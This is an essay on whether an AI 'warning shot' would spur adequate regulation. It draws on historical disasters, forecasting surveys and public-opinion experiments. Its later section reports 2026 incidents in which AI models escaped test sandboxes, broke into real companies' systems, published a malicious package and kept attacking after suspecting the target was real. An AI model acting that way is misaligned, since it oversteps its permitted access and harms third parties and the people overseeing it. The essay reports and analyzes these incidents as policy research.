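Another objection was that AI would be harder to control than nuclear power, because a reactor needs uranium, which inspectors can detect, while anyone can order AI chips and copy software. lc answered that regulators could put AI companies through the same kind of hurdles as drug companies, and that moving research abroad rarely works because the funding and talent stay behind. But when asked how much this would slow AGI, lc expected it to "extend timelines a little". That is a much weaker claim than the post's title suggests, and Soares could accept it without changing his conclusion.

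The culprit may also be hard to identify. One commenter imagined a nuclear warhead going off in a city after an AI had perhaps taken over its controls. In this scenario, some experts blame the AI, while others blame hackers, terrorists or poor security. The case against the AI becomes fairly convincing a year later, when the disaster is no longer news.

To gauge the scale of the reaction, lc looked to the attacks of September 11, 2001, and predicted new agencies, much larger intelligence budgets and "a war in the wrong country". Soares and Yudkowsky use the invasion of Iraq similarly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both accounts describe an enormous but partly misdirected response.

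### Chernobyl and the ozone hole

Three Mile Island led to no treaty, because the damage stayed in the United States and other countries saw nothing that required one. The Option Space compares it with three other cases to find out when a warning shot leads to an international agreement. The study starts from the political scientist John Kingdon's account of policy windows, short periods in which an event makes a large change politically possible. A window opens when people recognize a problem, have a workable solution and face favorable politics all at once. The study identifies five conditions that make an agreement more likely:

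- an established institution with the expertise and standing to bring countries together
- clear evidence of what caused the harm
- harm that crosses borders
- political incentives that favor cooperation
- solutions that countries can adopt quickly.

Chernobyl met more or less all of them. The reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on April 26, 1986, and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected it, and Moscow admitted the accident under Swedish pressure. The Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which already had experts whom both sides in the Cold War trusted and lawyers who could draft treaties. Within five months, countries had agreed on two binding conventions.

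Governments adopted the two conventions very quickly, but these had modest aims. One obliges countries to notify others of a nuclear accident, and the other covers assistance afterward. Neither made another meltdown much less likely. An equivalent agreement on AI might require governments to report dangerous incidents promptly, which would be useful but would not by itself stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

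The accident also led nuclear operators around the world to form an association to inspect one another's plants. They modeled it on the American industry body founded in 1979. So even if a smaller warning shot brings no treaty, it can help by leading to an institution that people can copy after a larger warning shot.

The response to ozone depletion comes closest to being adequate. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer. The chemical industry held off regulation for about ten years. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and countries agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987. They have since phased out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels.

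By the time the ozone hole appeared, the United Nations Environment Programme had done the preparatory work for negotiations, and the manufacturer DuPont had developed profitable alternatives. DuPont then supported regulation, which made it easier for the Reagan administration, usually hostile to environmental rules, to push for a strong treaty. Negotiators planned to start with modest limits and tighten them later. They also threatened trade sanctions and created a fund for developing countries.

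When COVID-19 began, a suitable institution already existed, and the harm across borders was obvious. But countries quarreled over the pandemic's cause, and wealthy governments had strong reasons to secure vaccines for their own people first. According to the study, AI will probably be harder still, because no international body has both technical expertise in AI and the authority to convene rival powers, and because investigators may struggle to tell whether the model, its deployment or an attacker caused an accident. These conditions overlap with MIRI's criteria for a successful warning shot, though the study puts more weight on existing institutions.

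### The atomic bomb

A warning can also speed up the thing it warns about. In a comment on Soares's post, Jacob Cannell gave the example of the atomic bomb. H. G. Wells described atomic weapons in his novel *The World Set Free*, and the physicist Leo Szilard later realized that they might be feasible. Nobody listened to Szilard until he recruited Albert Einstein, and then Western governments rushed to build the bomb. Cannell concluded that it may be just as well that most eminent experts were not yet convinced of the danger from AI, because governments would predictably respond by accelerating its development.

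The analogy has an obvious weakness, because Szilard and Einstein were not reporting an accident. They gave the American government a reason to hurry by warning, as world war approached, that Germany might get the bomb first. A disaster in which AI systems escaped their own makers' control would be a different kind of warning. But officials who trust their own developers more than a rival's could still take it as a reason to hurry, as in Tan's model of a race.

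Governments did later restrain nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and agreed to a partial test ban in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Mau guessed that slowing the spread of these weapons had been much harder than banning gain-of-function research would be, because the incentives to get them were much bigger. If so, this is the kind of example Kokotajlo was looking for, of governments handling a harder problem sanely. Lawrence Chan agreed about the difficulty but pointed out that both superpowers wanted to stop the spread and could pressure the smaller states they protected. Mau thought a clear warning shot might give the United States and China a similar interest in discouraging risky AI.

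But the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. A ban on superintelligence would have to bind the leading countries themselves.

### What people are willing to give up

Anders Sandberg reportedly found that bans are easy when people don't much want the banned thing, and most of these cases fit that pattern. Kaj Sotala, recalling the finding from memory, gave three examples: chemical weapons are not very effective in modern war, CFCs had equally good substitutes, and few people wanted human cloning. Gain-of-function research probably belongs on the same list. Chan thought banning it should be about as hard as banning chemical weapons, yet the United States took years to stop funding it.

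AI companies want to build superintelligence today, but the ozone case suggests that this could change. DuPont wanted to sell CFCs until it had something else to sell. A profitable alternative might change what AI companies want too, though it would have to compete with what they expect to earn from superintelligence.

### What a few cases cannot prove

Soares chose one failure, lc chose one dramatic reaction, and The Option Space selected well-documented events that people already discuss in connection with AI, so these cases are not a random sample. Forgotten accidents are missing, and they may be the most common kind. To estimate how often governments respond adequately, someone would have to start with a list of alarming events and then look up what followed each one.

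The study also bases its five conditions on only four cases. If each condition is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and four cases can cover at most four of them. Nearly every condition was favorable for Chernobyl and the ozone hole, so those cases can't show which ones mattered. Political incentives are especially hard to judge in hindsight, because people who know that a treaty followed are inclined to call the politics favorable. The study presents its conditions as a rough map and doesn't claim that they predict outcomes.

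Its most useful comparison may be the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, which it mentions only briefly. Fukushima received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, but led only to a non-binding action plan. Perhaps the politics were worse, or perhaps countries saw less need for new treaties because they already had the conventions of 1986. These explanations have different implications for AI, and comparing the severity of the accidents doesn't show which is right.

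## What forecasters expected and what followed the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026

Past disasters involved reactors, chemicals and viruses, so several groups have asked forecasters how people would respond to one caused by AI. The early forecasts suggested that a warning shot would make new rules more likely, but forecasters disagreed about whether it would leave the world safer.

### Forecasts from 2023 and 2024

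In 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, held a two-day workshop for about 20 forecasters and specialists. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023), published that May, reports their median answers. Five or six people typically answered each question. The median forecast that the United States would limit the computing power used in training runs by 2025 was 30 percent if a "moderate" AI catastrophe happened first and 10 percent if none did.

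To count as a moderate catastrophe, an event only had to be bad enough for a head of state or senior official of a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. The forecasters put the chance of one by 2030 at 80 percent. They expected a warning shot to triple the chance of a serious limit, but still thought a limit would probably not come. The United States had no such limit by the end of 2025. That was the more likely outcome with or without a warning shot, so it is only weak evidence about the forecast.

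In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people for the Forecasting Research Institute. Eleven were worried about AI, and eleven were skeptics, mostly superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting contests). After eight weeks of discussion, the median worried participant put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse by 2100 at 20 percent, while the median skeptic put it at 0.12 percent.

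Participants also estimated how various events before 2030 would change that risk. These are the worried group's medians:

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% | 32% | 22% |
| Two AI disasters, the second much larger (ten-minute estimate) | 9% | 37% | 23% |
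| The same two disasters (one-hour estimate) | 5% | 17% | 23% |
| The United States requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 21% | 21% |
| The United States adopts at least five of twelve proposed AI policies | 36% | 18% | 28% |
| Countries enforce an international pause of at least six months | 5% | 9% | 22% |

In quick estimates, the worried group judged that the two disasters would raise the risk, but when participants spent about an hour on the question, they judged that the disasters would lower it. Even then, they disagreed very widely around the median, with one putting the risk after such disasters at 6 percent and another at 90 percent.

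The rows on policy fit Soares's distinction between a response and an adequate one. The group strongly expected a testing requirement but thought it would make no difference, and they thought the measure that would more than halve the risk was very unlikely. But none of these estimates was conditional on a warning shot happening first. Six of the eleven worried participants lowered their overall estimates during the project, and three of them cited how politicians and the public had reacted to recent AI progress as a reason.

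McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) got a gloomier answer in *Conditional Trees*. They wrote 75 forecasting questions from interviews with 24 people and gave a shortlist to a group of experts, four to six of whom answered each question. The warning shot was an event by 2030 in which AI systems shut many people in a country out of ordinary life, for example by keeping at least 5 percent of adults from voting in a national election or by freezing the assets of 1 percent of the population for over a year. Five experts put its probability at 37 percent on average. They said such an event would make them 1.9 times as likely to expect AI to cause human extinction by 2100. That multiplier would raise the whole expert group's average estimate from 17 to about 32 percent.

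The studies' results may differ partly because the studies describe different events. People would probably react more strongly to mass deaths than to computers that lock citizens out of their bank accounts. With so few forecasters, the difference could also be due to chance.

### Why a useful response can still go with higher risk

Reading either result as a forecast about governments is also problematic. A warning shot may cause people to act, but it is also evidence that AI is dangerous, and most participants in the 2023 collaboration seem to have counted both effects.

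An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. Without a warning shot, the risk of catastrophe is 40 percent if AI is hard to control and 4 percent if it is easy. The chance of a warning shot is 40 percent in the hard case and 5 percent in the easy one. If one happens, the response cuts the risk by a quarter. This person's overall estimate of the risk starts at about 20 percent. After a warning shot it rises to 27 percent, even though the response reduces the risk, because the shot is strong evidence that AI is hard to control.

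So the experts' higher estimates don't show that they expected governments to fail. To test Soares's claim, a forecaster would have to compare the risk after the same warning shot with and without a response.

One question in the conditional-trees study comes close to testing Soares's argument. It describes a future in which AI systems kill more than a million people by 2050 without anyone intending it, and experts then judge that the world's response hasn't noticeably reduced the risk of similar events. Seven superforecasters gave this a 6 percent chance. On average, they said it would multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 23, though one strong opinion heavily influenced that figure. Because the question combines the deaths with the poor response, the answers don't show how likely a poor response would be once the deaths had occurred.

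### The 2026 forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the general public conducted between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters put it at 70 percent. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happened, had an even chance of happening by 2035. They most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

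Experts and superforecasters also gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts put the chance of this happening by 2028 at 25 percent. Those who expected a long wait argued that companies' voluntary restraint was taking the place of government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

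Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. This didn't meet the survey's condition, because Anthropic had already released the models. But the government had taken a drastic step much sooner than the forecasts might suggest. It also quickly lifted the restrictions on Fable 5. Anthropic announced their end on June 30, 18 days after the order, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*. The same issue also reports that the government decided to restrict access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

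Forecasters were less hopeful about lasting rules. On the Metaculus question *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, 820 people put the chance of either in 2026 at 21 percent. Their forecast takes account of news from late June.

### What the public wants

An incident can change people's views of AI well beyond the incident itself. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke tested this with 1,985 Americans in June 2024 (*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, 2025). Some participants read a short text about campaigns that used AI to deceive voters, for example by faking recordings of candidates. Others read about more ordinary campaign uses, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then said whether they agreed that the development, training and use of powerful AI should be "stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being".

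In the control group, 29 percent agreed, compared with 38 percent of those who had read about deception. Reading about a fairly narrow misuse thus made people more willing to stop powerful AI altogether, which is some evidence against the fear that the public will blame each accident on a particular villain and draw no wider lesson. But participants answered just after reading the text, and agreeing required no sacrifice. The experiment doesn't show whether they would feel the same a month later, or if a ban took away tools they use.

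A second experiment, with 4,451 people, helps explain why such support doesn't easily become policy. Jungherr and colleagues told participants that candidates from one of the two main parties had used AI deceptively. Democrats became more supportive of a halt whichever party was to blame, but Democrats, Republicans and independents didn't think any less of the guilty party. Politicians have little reason to change course if they expect voters to disapprove but not to punish anyone.

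AI also competes with other issues for voters' attention. In the 2023 collaboration, both the worried group and the skeptics gave a 5 percent chance that at least 15 percent of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in a poll at the start of 2030. The public also seems less worried about a disaster than experts are. In the 2026 survey, the median member of the public gave the major harm event a 35 percent chance, while experts gave it 62 percent.

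### The incidents

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model in attacks on about 30 organizations. People chose the targets of those attacks, but in the best-known incidents of 2026, AI models broke into real organizations during tests without anyone intending it.

OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own tests. *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests* (Moyo, 2026) reports that Anthropic went through more than 141,000 test runs and found that three Claude models had entered the live systems of three organizations, in incidents dating back to April. The models were taking part in hacking exercises that Anthropic ran with the outside firm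 Irregular.

The harm appears to have been limited. Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* that one model got into a working database, another published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case by September 9. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026).

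People could draw two different lessons from these events. One is that the test was badly prepared and needed better isolation, since Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation when a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The other is that the models behaved recklessly, a problem that will remain if a company only fixes its test environments. Open Magazine's *Claude Found the Internet* (2026) recounts that an older Claude model continued its attack after suspecting that the target was real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

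The latest warning came on December 5, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) names no algorithms and says there is no immediate threat to the public. The warning concerns what AI can do when it works as intended, and it points to misuse more than to misalignment. The obvious danger is that someone else will find the same weaknesses and exploit them.

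### What governments and companies did

Some of the responses are defenses against misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses before telling the public, withheld their methods, and moved their own switch to newer cryptographic standards up to the first half of 2027. The June order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 was also a defense against misuse, because it controlled who could use the models. It came before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins, so it can't have been a response to those disclosures. According to Open Magazine, Anthropic has also begun a broader program to strengthen its security as it prepares for more capable models.

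Most of the other measures involve disclosure and testing. Anthropic's review is the clearest case of an incident causing a response, since Alspach says OpenAI's disclosure prompted it. The US government has also said it will test leading models before the public can use them. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls this a sharp reversal of the White House's earlier hands-off policy.

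On November 9, six other countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made broader promises by signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

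China's economic planning agency said on November 3 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). For now these are a plan and an appeal, and either could lead to testing rules or something stricter.

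President Trump's position is harder to place, because it kept changing:

- On September 14 Trump dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026).
- On October 4 the president announced a task force led by the director of national intelligence, the subject of the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026).
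- In early November Trump accepted the idea of "guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026).
- On November 19 Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed robust regulation, as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

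In less than two months, the president went from calling the danger a hoax to accepting some precautions. The condition about China also fits the game theorists' models of a race.

There are almost no limits on development. The restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 limited who could use finished models but didn't stop anyone from training the next ones. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but neither statement is a commitment to stop. The testing firm Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) that Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks on November 18.

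### How much a few months can show

Governments and companies have responded to AI incidents. Soares argued that the response would not be enough, and so far nobody has adopted a measure that would clearly stop or greatly slow the development of a superintelligence, which is what he would predict.

The lack of a treaty on AI by December 2026 is weak evidence about whether one will come, because one would expect none at this stage even if Soares were wrong. Only four and a half months separate OpenAI's disclosure from the cryptography announcement. Even the modest conventions after Chernobyl took five months, and the Montreal Protocol came about two years after the news of the ozone hole.

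The break-ins were also mild compared with the disasters that forecasters had in mind. They fall well short of MIRI's criteria for a successful warning shot, since they were hardly visceral and people could easily blame a faulty test. A weak response to them fits the worry that people will get used to small failures, especially if companies treat each one as a security problem to patch, but it doesn't show how governments would act after thousands of deaths.

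It is also unclear how much the incidents contributed to what governments did. AI was advancing quickly during the same months, and officials were worried about China, so some of these measures might have come anyway. A better test will be possible at Guterres's deadline of November 2027, 16 months after the first disclosure. By then it should be possible to see whether any government has kept a limit on the leading developers in place for more than 18 days.
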